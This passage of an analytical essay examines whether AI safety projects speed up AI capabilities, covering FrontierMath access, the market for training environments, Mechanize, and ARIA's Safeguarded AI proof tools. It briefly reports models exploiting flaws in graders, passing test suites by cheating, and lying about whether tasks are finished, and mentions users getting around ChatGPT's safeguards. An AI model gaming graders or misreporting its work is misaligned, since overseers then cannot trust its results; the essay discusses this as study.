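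This comparison would detect heavy memorisation but could easily miss a small advantage. The easier tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so luck could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 15 points. The comparison also can't detect a benefit that applies equally to both groups. If OpenAI used the visible problems to choose a better training method, its model would improve on the hidden ones too.

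Developers can score well on FrontierMath without private access to its problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff typed the questions into Google's system of the same name, and that the developers saw neither the questions nor the system's work during the test. The system scored 48%, but this isn't a fair comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% because Google's system had no limit on how much computing it could use. Claude Fable 5 later beat GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had access to the problems and Anthropic didn't.

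### What a developer gains without training on a test

The strongest complaint on LessWrong was about this kind of indirect benefit. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself, OpenAI could have sent in a finished model and received a score. With its own copy, OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked, compare many versions of a model and keep the methods that worked best. One commenter thought most of the benefit would come from trying out new designs on small models.

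That is probably wrong for FrontierMath as it stood in 2024, because the problems were too hard for small models. If a model solves a share p of n problems, chance alone typically moves its score by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On FrontierMath's 250 problems, the typical error in a score of 2% is 0.9 percentage points. A new method that doubled a small model's score from 1% to 2% would add two or three correct answers, which could easily be luck. For a strong model, an improvement from 25% to 35% would add 25 correct answers, and the typical error would be only about three points. FrontierMath was therefore more useful for decisions late in a model's development, such as how long to let it think, which tools to give it, or which of several nearly finished versions to release. It became more useful for measuring smaller models as they improved.

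If OpenAI received the mathematicians' full solutions as well as their answers, it could also use them to check whether a reward model correctly identifies good steps in research-level maths, much as it had done with PRM800K on competition problems. This would not require training any model on the problems.

McAleese said that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are "incredibly valuable". The contractor asked what they could be valuable for, apart from marketing, if not for guiding development. By 2026, OpenAI had examined its results closely enough to notice that many problems were faulty. Examining results that closely also shows what the model gets wrong, but it isn't public whether OpenAI changed its training as a result.

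FrontierMath may have mattered more as a public goal. OpenAI included it in the o3 announcement in December 2024 and put Astra's Tier 4 score in the opening paragraph of that model's launch post. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads on maths but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Extra effort on maths at OpenAI could explain this, but FrontierMath needn't have been the reason for that effort. Maths answers are easy to check automatically, so any company using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has a good reason to work on maths.

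The evidence can't show that FrontierMath caused any of the improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it ran the problems during development, which decisions depended on the results, or what it would have used instead. The rise in scores isn't proof either, because companies without access also improved.

OpenAI could have afforded a private substitute for FrontierMath. A commenter estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for a company of its size. If OpenAI had hired mathematicians directly, it would probably have had a similar benchmark within months, though some would have refused and others would have charged more. It couldn't so easily have bought a score from an independent group that the public would trust, so Epoch's name probably added more to the publicity than to the research.

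Some people who accepted that FrontierMath might speed up AI still thought it was worth making. One commenter's best guess was that the benefit of informing the world outweighed the harm of the acceleration, because how abruptly AI improves matters more than when it improves. A critic replied that Epoch avoided talking about the risks in public, so people would see the scores without learning why they should worry.

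### Epoch's later benchmarks

Epoch has since been more open about its funding. When xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement, and published a Tier 4 score of just 2%.

Epoch AI has also changed who can use its tests. Its Open Problems benchmark began with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The charity Schmidt Sciences paid for this first set. In its *FrontierMath* announcement, Epoch published the questions and offered to sell everyone access, on the same terms, to the verifiers that check a model's attempts. Any company that pays can use them, but none can buy an exclusive advantage.

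In 2026, Epoch added 68 unsolved problems from a public collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Burnham explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that, with a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

Unsolved problems avoid much of the trouble over a sponsor's access, because there are no solutions to see. They are also of little use for reinforcement learning while models almost always fail at them. But they can't serve as a lasting benchmark. Once someone solves a question, the next model could look up the answer, so Epoch removes it from Open Problems.

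## The market for training environments and what a free release adds

One commenter estimated that FrontierMath cost at most $2 million. AI companies now spend far more on tasks for training their models. In September 2025, journalists reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Barber and Denain repeat this figure in an Epoch AI newsletter article, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups that sell environments.

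Figures like this support the strongest argument that safety releases hardly matter. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. If a safety group published 500 carefully checked tasks, a lab could buy 500 similar ones for between $100,000 and $1 million, at most a thousandth of the budget Anthropic was considering. A lab that wants such tasks probably has them already or can order them, so the release saves it a small expense at most.

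### What the labs buy

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly how much they spend on environments. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI paying over $10 million for single environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. Lambert's figures are hearsay, and the $1 billion was only a plan. Even $1 billion is small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

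*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that more than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A simple copy of a website, on which an agent could practise ordering food, cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product like Slack, the office messaging service. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence.

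The market has grown quickly since then. The Information reports that annualised revenue at Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, rose from $1 million to over $60 million within months. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026. Its investors include an OpenAI researcher, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor, a much larger training-data company, bought Deeptune less than four months after the raise, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. New sellers are still entering the market, including Plato, which raised $16 million in October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato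 raises $16M to build fake offices*.

Labs also build environments themselves. Barber and Denain give three reasons: building in-house avoids paying the seller's profit margin, it keeps the lab's training priorities secret, and the lab's own staff are the experts in some subjects, such as AI research.

But the high prices are also a reason to doubt the argument. The SWE-smith team made about 50,000 programming tasks for $1,360, or less than three cents each, and published them. If any task would do, labs wouldn't pay $200 or more. They pay because bad tasks are common and expensive to train on. Models exploit flaws in the grader, and one seller told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Another called maintaining quality while producing more tasks the "number one bottleneck". One interviewee thought the best people for this work were probably "the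 people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Some of those people work on AI safety and release their tasks for free.

### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, who had apologised in January 2025 for Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath, announced a new company, Mechanize, that spring. He founded it with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two other Epoch researchers. They planned to sell virtual workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They believed AI models could not yet do most jobs because they were unreliable and went off course during long tasks. They expected that training models in simulations of everything people do at work would fix this and have enormous commercial value.

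Many people in AI safety were appalled. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor", according to Fortune. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, respected the founders' earlier work but thought automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans", the Arab Times reports. Others compared the company to Anthropic, which was also started by people with ties to the safety movement and also made AI more capable.

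Some critics went further and accused the founders of using money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of Epoch, to develop a business idea. Others objected that Open Philanthropy had never funded Mechanize, and one of the accusers conceded that there was no firm evidence that the founders were building the company while still at Epoch. But the founders did gain useful experience at Epoch, where they studied what drives AI progress and Besiroglu helped create FrontierMath. Safety funding can speed up AI development by training people who later work on capabilities, even if they take no files with them.

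The founders soon made an economic case for expensive tasks. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing power a lab uses to train on one task. They expected a typical attempt to run to about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, that is $7.50. With 64 attempts at the task, the cost is

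64 × $7.50 = $480

A lab uses each task in several training runs. Over five runs, training on one task costs $2,400. Spending that much makes little sense if the task is a $100 one that teaches the model nothing, so they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Mechanize's founders had an interest in this conclusion, because the company sells carefully made tasks. The price xAI charges customers probably also overstates what computing costs a lab. When Barber and Denain did their interviews some months later, most tasks still cost less than the founders had predicted, and a $20,000 task was rare. But the founders' basic point is sound, and it applies to free tasks too. A lab that trains on a free task with a faulty grader wastes the computing power, so it might reasonably ignore a careless release and pay for something better. A release with excellent graders could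 be worth more to the lab than the price of buying similar tasks.

Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in an April 2026 funding round, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, although the company raised only $9.1 million and had at most about 50 employees.

One critic complained that the founders freed themselves from any moral obligation by treating the future as already determined. People who publish safety benchmarks sometimes make a similar defense, saying that someone else would have made the tasks. Christiano's point about RLHF, that doing something sooner still makes a difference, applies to both arguments.

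Some safety researchers have also considered selling environments that teach models to behave well, for example by lying less or by not breaking security rules. A supporter argued that current models lie so often about whether they have finished a task that nobody could pick out a lie told for a worse reason. If models rarely lied, a monitor could treat every lie as a warning. A sceptic expected most such businesses to drift into ordinary capabilities work, for instance by selling an environment for navigating Wikipedia on the grounds that it reduces made-up answers. Labs would buy it whether or not it made anything safer, so the founders could not tell from sales alone whether they were doing any good.

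### Would better environments cause a jump?

In 2025, some people expected AI to improve much faster once labs had good environments, because earlier ones had been so poor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He agreed that better environments would drive a good part of the progress over the next year or two, but thought they had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won improvements, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it. If the improvements stopped, progress would fall below the trend.

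Even if companies had only just started to take environments seriously, he argued, the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as valuable, so the overall pace would change little. He expected AI systems to learn to build environments gradually, first helping people to build mediocre ones, and guessed that they might need about three years before they could make high-quality ones mostly on their own. By 2026, Zhou and colleagues' agents at Meta were already making small, artificial training tasks.

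Greenblatt also calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. At any of these prices, a few hundred free tasks would be a tiny addition.

Greenblatt compared future progress with the existing trend, which already includes the effect of free releases, so his argument does not show that releases have no effect. Without them, progress might have been slower. He does give a reason to think the difference is usually small, which is that developers who lack one input move their effort to another, but this applies only when they have another input to turn to.

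### Developers who can't simply buy

Chinese labs look like an obvious example. When Lambert visited most of the leading ones in 2026, researchers told him that China's data industry was relatively poor and that they often preferred to build their own environments. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, puts the country's budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or very roughly $280 million. It describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the workers at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was good and the rest was padding. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that buyers have started to train with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

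But Chinese labs also buy from American companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises an estimate, passed on by two entrepreneurs, that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The estimate covers all kinds of data work, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments. Kourabi and Patel believe environments from one American seller, Surge, played a huge part in improving two Chinese models. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese customers.

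In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) proposes that the US government restrict the sale of custom training data and environments to Chinese developers. The rule would exempt anything open to the general public, partly to avoid a conflict with free-speech law. If the government adopted it, free releases would matter much more to Chinese labs, because they would be among the few American environments those labs could still legally get.

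Academics and small companies can't afford commercial training environments, so a free one may be the only one they ever train on.

### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below shows how these differences change the answer. It is an illustration, and most of the inputs are guesses.

Take one skill, such as fixing software bugs, and assume that a developer improves at it in proportion to the number of useful tasks it has. A free release supplies a share *s* of those tasks. Without the release, the developer would improve at only 1 − *s* of full speed until it bought, built or found a substitute *d* months later. By then it would be behind by

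*s* × *d* months

If the release reaches *n* of the *N* developers in a group, the average acceleration across the group is

*A* = *s* × *d* × *n* / *N*

Suppose the release has 2,000 tasks, which would cost $400,000 to $4 million at the usual prices. That is enough tasks to improve a model. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks and raised its score on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%.

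The first row of the table describes labs that have each spent $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 apiece, so the release adds 2,000 tasks to each lab's million. The second row is based on the 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub that, according to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model. The shares in the other three rows are invented, as are all the delays and the numbers of developers.

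| Situation | Share of useful tasks (*s*) | Months until a substitute (*d*) | Gain for each developer reached | Developers reached | Average gain (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, labs with huge budgets | 0.2% | 1 | 1.5 hours | 10 of 10 | 1.5 hours |
| Ordinary tasks, labs that collect their own from GitHub | 7.5% | 2 | 4.5 days | 5 of 10 | 2 days |
| Tasks that only a few experts can write | 30% | 9 | 2.7 months | 4 of 10 | 1.1 months |
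| A new type of verifier | 50% | 12 | 6 months | 4 of 10 | 2.4 months |
| Developers who can't afford to buy | 80% | 12 | 9.6 months | 8 of 10 | 7.7 months |

The time saved in the first row stays negligible under almost any reasonable assumptions. Even if nine in ten of the tasks those labs had bought were useless, the release would save them only about 14 hours. People who say safety releases don't matter are usually thinking of this case, and they are right about it.

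The fourth row is much more sensitive. A new type of verifier lets developers train on work that only people could grade before, and tools for formal proof might be an example. Money doesn't help much until someone has worked out how to do the checking. But if another group would publish the same idea in two months, the gain for each developer would fall from six months to one. The people who build a verifier can often make a fair guess at when another group would publish, because they know who else is working on the problem.

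The average gain, *A*, depends on how many developers are reached, but it can mislead about how far the frontier moves. If only one leading lab adopts the new verifier, *A* is 0.6 months, but that lab gains six months. If it was already the best at the skill, the frontier also moves forward by six months. In the last row, the average gain is the largest, yet the frontier doesn't move because every developer that benefits is behind it. The danger in that case is that more developers gain the capability, which may matter a lot for hacking and very little for bookkeeping.

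These gains are also in one skill. If a skill accounts for a twentieth of a lab's overall progress, a six-month gain in it brings overall progress forward by only about nine days. AI research is an exception because it feeds into every other skill.

A count of tasks can overstate *s*, especially for older releases. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Most of SWE-bench Verified must now be too easy for the best models to learn from, though a small company's model still could.

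The formula also leaves out the effect of a public score. Huxiu reports that Chinese data companies sell packs of tasks drawn from the same sources as a benchmark's questions, so that developers can raise their scores quickly. The benchmark's release supplies none of those tasks, so *s* is zero, but nobody would have bought the packs without the benchmark.

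## ARIA's plan to give AI labs proof tools to train on

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, openly wants one of its safety projects to make AI models more capable, whereas in most of the earlier cases any speed-up was a side effect. The project, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, is building tools for proving that software and other systems are safe. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, said in 2025 that ARIA would give the tools away so that AI labs could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning, the skill of writing specifications and proofs that a machine can check.

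### The original plan

Dalrymple started from the view that testing can't show that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper proposes "guaranteed safe AI" instead. Engineers write a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

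Take an AI that controls part of an electricity grid, one of the uses ARIA had in mind. The world model would describe how demand, power stations and cables behave, including what the engineers don't know about them. The specification might limit the chance that the AI causes a blackout:

P(blackout with the AI, but none if it had done nothing) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number that the people affected should ideally help choose. The second half of the condition excludes blackouts that a storm would have caused anyway.

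To prove that the AI stays under the limit, the engineers need a certificate, a piece of mathematics that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never below 0, is at least 1 in any blackout, and never rises on average from one moment to the next. If the grid starts with a score of V₀, it follows that

P(any blackout, ever) ≤ V₀

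A starting score of 0.001 therefore guarantees that the chance of a blackout is at most one in 1,000. Nobody could work out such a score by hand for a grid run by a neural network, but another AI system can search for one. The checker only has to confirm the score's three properties, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to overstate what could go wrong. They admit that "harm" is hard to define formally. Engineers can define a blackout exactly, but writing down every way a chatbot might hurt someone would be much harder.

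*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, describes a plan to put this design into practice as a "gatekeeper". Powerful AI models would help build narrower systems, each with a guarantee for its particular job, and people would use only those. If a check failed during operation, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

Dalrymple hoped this would eventually change how countries and companies compete. He thought they might agree to use the most powerful AI only in this way if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

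The programme had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA would publish the tools as open-source software, partly so that rival countries could check each other's certificates. The machine-learning team would keep its work secret, including its ideas for algorithms. Dalrymple's reason was that success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse in addition to reducing the risk of AI accidents". Presumably, criminals could also use a reliable way to make an AI follow any specification.

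But in 2024, Dalrymple already wanted the open tools to include an interface through which training software could submit a neural network for checking and, if the proof failed, get back a counterexample or a useful error message.

### The cancelled award

*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call for proposals, offered £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. The organisation had to be a British non-profit with first-class security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, and applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA also asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking into account the general progress of AI, which amounts to estimating counterfactual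 acceleration.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the selection at once, and its chief executive agreed.

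The interview's main evidence was METR's time horizon estimates. These come mostly from software and research engineering tasks, and a model could write good code without being able to prove anything about it. But later results support Dalrymple's forecast. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, describes a team that used a general-purpose AI model to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The model had no special training in theorem proving and was built without ARIA's £18 million.

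ARIA moved the money to the proof tools. The precautions it had planned for the machine-learning work were dropped along with the award, and AI companies would now develop the same abilities under whatever rules they chose. ARIA didn't create that risk, since it had no power to stop the companies, but it then decided to help them by giving them proof tools to train on.

### Why ARIA wants labs to train on the tools

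Dalrymple said in an interview that AI companies were eager for difficult new training tasks, and that ARIA's tools and examples "could be invaluable for them". The examples might include verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. The toolkit would be open source so that labs could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities".

The first of his two reasons was that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Suppose a model has to write a firewall that blocks every message from an unapproved sender, and the grader tests it with 1,000 forged messages. The model could pass by blocking some feature that all the forgeries share. A proof checker would reject that program, because the model must prove that no unapproved message can get through. The model could still cheat if the specification were faulty.

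This could be very useful to a lab, because robust graders are hard to make. A trusted proof checker works for every task written in its language, so the lab can concentrate on the specifications. ARIA would give away a verifier as well as tasks, and a new verifier is the kind of release most likely to speed up a leading lab.

Labs already train models with proof checkers. Ammann's reading list for the programme includes two such projects, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both of which used reinforcement learning. ARIA's verifier would mainly add a wider range of things to prove, especially about physical machinery, random events and neural networks.

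Dalrymple's other reason was that training on the tools would make them more valuable. If the next generation of models is better at proving things with ARIA's toolkit, everyone who uses those models with the toolkit benefits. He called this a "win-win". ARIA's £18 million is tiny compared with what the biggest labs spend on training, but the plan lets it get a lot of work done cheaply, because labs that train on its tools pay for the computing.

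A lab that makes a model better at formal reasoning can sell it for any purpose or use it in its own research. Dalrymple didn't discuss those uses in the interview, so he didn't show that the gain to safety would outweigh any harm from them.

### The 2026 thesis

By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change of direction: AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the original plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. Companies did make it openly available, and a gatekeeper offers little protection against an attacker who can use a powerful model without one. ARIA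 therefore decided to concentrate on making society harder to attack.

The toolkit in Ammann's thesis starts with a common language for describing systems that mix software, machinery, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares this goal to the 1970 theory of databases that led to the query language SQL. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

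A second group of researchers is working on a database where AI agents can store models, specifications and proofs. Many agents could explore different ideas at once on their own copies and merge the results later. The database could reject any change without a valid proof.

Other parts of the toolkit are for people. If AI writes the proofs and a machine checks them, most of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants software that helps people write these and points out hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Social scientists are studying who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, and how a regulator can trust a company's proof.

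The database is the part most useful for training. Ammann wants proof checking to be fast and to run in parallel, perhaps beside the language model that writes the proofs, and wants the system to keep failed attempts and counterexamples. She says these features would help agents search for proofs. But reinforcement learning also depends on fast grading, which is why Zhou and colleagues shrank their machine-learning tasks. ARIA could hardly make its toolkit less useful for training without also making it less useful for proving things.

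Work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default. Teams building applications may keep parts of their work private, particularly if the work is sensitive or they hope to sell it. Ammann lists labs among the groups that should be able to build on the toolkit, but doesn't repeat Dalrymple's plan for labs to train on it.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Engineers have proved important properties of real software before, but very slowly. The proof for the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes that AI can make such proofs routine, and argues that provably correct software would give defenders the advantage.

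ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, sets out an eight-week cycle. One team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. A separate team, able to watch all the work, then spends a week trying to break it. The builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. The cycle includes attackers because a proof can't reveal that a specification left something out. By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. If the teams publish their specifications and proofs, labs will also get realistic examples to train on.

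Ammann ends with open questions. The approach assumes that people can get a lot of help from AI agents without trusting them blindly, but the amount of help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. She is unsure whether it is safe to assume that leading models will stay reasonably easy to steer through 2030. She also asks how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity, who will maintain the toolkit after the programme ends in late 2027, and what new problems success might bring.

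She doesn't discuss whether better formal reasoning could speed up AI in general, or what harm that might do. She comes closest when she asks how society can reduce the downsides of AI-assisted research instead of leaving them "as externalities". The omission is surprising because ARIA once wanted a secure facility for the programme's machine-learning work. ARIA may think that the labs are now so far ahead that its own contribution hardly matters, but that argument isn't in the thesis.

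### Coming anyway or coming sooner

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because it expected AI companies to develop the necessary abilities soon without its help. It then offered those companies tools for developing similar abilities. If ARIA was right about the timing, the tools can't help companies develop the abilities much sooner, so they can't be invaluable to them.

ARIA's two claims don't contradict each other if they are about different skills. Companies want models that are good at proofs because such models are useful in maths and software, so models may gain that general skill whatever ARIA does. They won't gain skill with ARIA's new languages in the same way, because hardly anything is written in those languages for a model to learn from. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark on which ordinary models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a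 third. Some languages fill in more of the proof automatically, which probably explains part of the spread, but the results suggest that a model can be good with one proof tool and poor with another.

In that case, training on ARIA's toolkit would mostly teach models to use the toolkit and would do little to speed up AI in general. This is the best defence of the release, but it is narrower than Dalrymple's, since he wanted labs to advance formal reasoning itself.

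ARIA also cannot easily argue that someone else would have built the toolkit, because both versions of the thesis describe ARIA programmes as seeking a capability "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The machine-learning award no longer met that standard in 2025. If the toolkit does meet it, ARIA deserves credit for the protection it brings and a share of the blame for any harmful acceleration.

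Any acceleration from the toolkit is still to come. ARIA was still building and testing the software in December 2026, and the 2025 schedule had engineers finishing it in August or September 2027, so it can hardly explain the progress that models have already made in formal reasoning. The longer it takes, the more general skill models will have gained without it, and the less it can speed up their progress. Stronger models may also be able to use the toolkit straight away, and ARIA would then get most of the safety benefit even if no lab trained on it.

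Before releasing the toolkit, ARIA could test whether labs would need to train on it by giving current models the manual and a held-out set of tasks. If the models did well, labs would have little need to train on the toolkit. If they did badly, ARIA could repeat the test on models that had trained on it, and include some proofs in Lean to see whether any improvement carried over to other tools.

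## Does skill at formal proof protect more than it endangers?

ARIA is giving away its proof tools because it expects them to help people who defend software more than people who attack it. The full argument for letting AI labs train on such tools has four premises:

1. AI models that are good at proofs make software much cheaper to secure.
2. Defenders gain more from this skill than attackers do.
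3. Training on proofs adds little to a model's general ability.
4. Models can't easily cheat a proof checker.

A release might still be worthwhile if one of these were false. For example, even if training on proofs made models better at many other things, the gain in security could be large enough to justify the release.

### The falling cost of proofs

Proofs like the one for the seL4 microkernel took experts so long that companies reserved them for small, critical components. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Some companies thought the work was worth paying for. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language that it and other companies use to write rules about who may access what. Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic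 library, in the programming language Rust and using Lean to prove the new code correct.

AI models can now write many such proofs. The benchmark that Ammann cites in ARIA's 2026 thesis tests "vericoding", in which a model gets a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. It has 12,504 specifications. Quinn Dougherty's newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reports that general-purpose models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves most routine steps of a proof to an automatic solver.

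The 82% seems to include every task that at least one of the models solved. Tan reports a combined Dafny result of 82.2%, while the best of the three models in Tan's table, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 67.5% on its own. For most tasks, each model had five attempts.

Vericoding also starts from a finished specification, which someone normally has to write. A harder benchmark, VerifyThisBench, gives the model only a description in ordinary language. The model must write a specification from that description, write the program and prove it correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, a strong model in early 2025, succeeded less than 4% of the time.

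Models have since produced much more ambitious proofs. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that at the end of July he began looking for a quick way to build such a checker. Another developer, Mario Carneiro, had already spent years on a verified checker called lean4lean.

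Better scaffolds help too. Tan's scaffold splits a proof into smaller goals and feeds the checker's error messages back to the model. It raised the pass rate on a small set of Lean tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% without extra training. But results were weak on Dalek-Bench, which Tan built from a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal. Proofs about a large, real codebase are still harder than the short exercises that make up most benchmarks.

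So the first premise looks largely right about the cost of writing proofs. The cost of deciding what to prove has fallen much less.

### A wrong program with a valid proof

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. Given 2, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 2. The engineer first requires only that the output be in ascending order, then adds a requirement whenever a wrong program meets the existing ones.

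| Requirement added | A wrong output for 2, 1, 2 that meets every requirement so far |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | an empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output is also in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input is also in the output | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each number appears equally often in both | none |

A program can meet the first four requirements on every possible input and still be wrong. One such program removes duplicates, sorts what is left, and adds copies of the smallest number to the front until the list is back to its original length. A proof checker would accept a proof that this program meets the specification. Tests that only used lists without repeats would also miss the fault, because the program sorts those lists correctly.

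The fifth requirement fixes the output. If count(v, L) is the number of times v appears in the list L, it says that for every number v,

count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Even this specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet the specification. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so even at a billion orders a second, the program could run for 77 years.

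Security specifications have similar gaps. For example, suppose a password checker compares characters one at a time and stops at the first mistake. An engineer can prove that it accepts only the right password, yet an attacker who times its replies can work out the password one character at a time. Dougherty calls this kind of problem the "world-spec gap".

Mistakes in a specification don't always let bad programs through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all three numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and a working proof checker will reject every attempt to prove it. Mistakes are dangerous when they leave a statement true but weaker than people think.

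Long specifications make such mistakes hard to spot. The AI company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, in Lean. To check that the Lean statement means what it should, a mathematician would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its AI-generated theorems. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A reader who saw only that the proof was "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

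Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof that came with it. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but readers can't rely on it to show that the written argument is sound.

### The critics and their opponents

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that formal methods face substantial difficulty at every step between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it.

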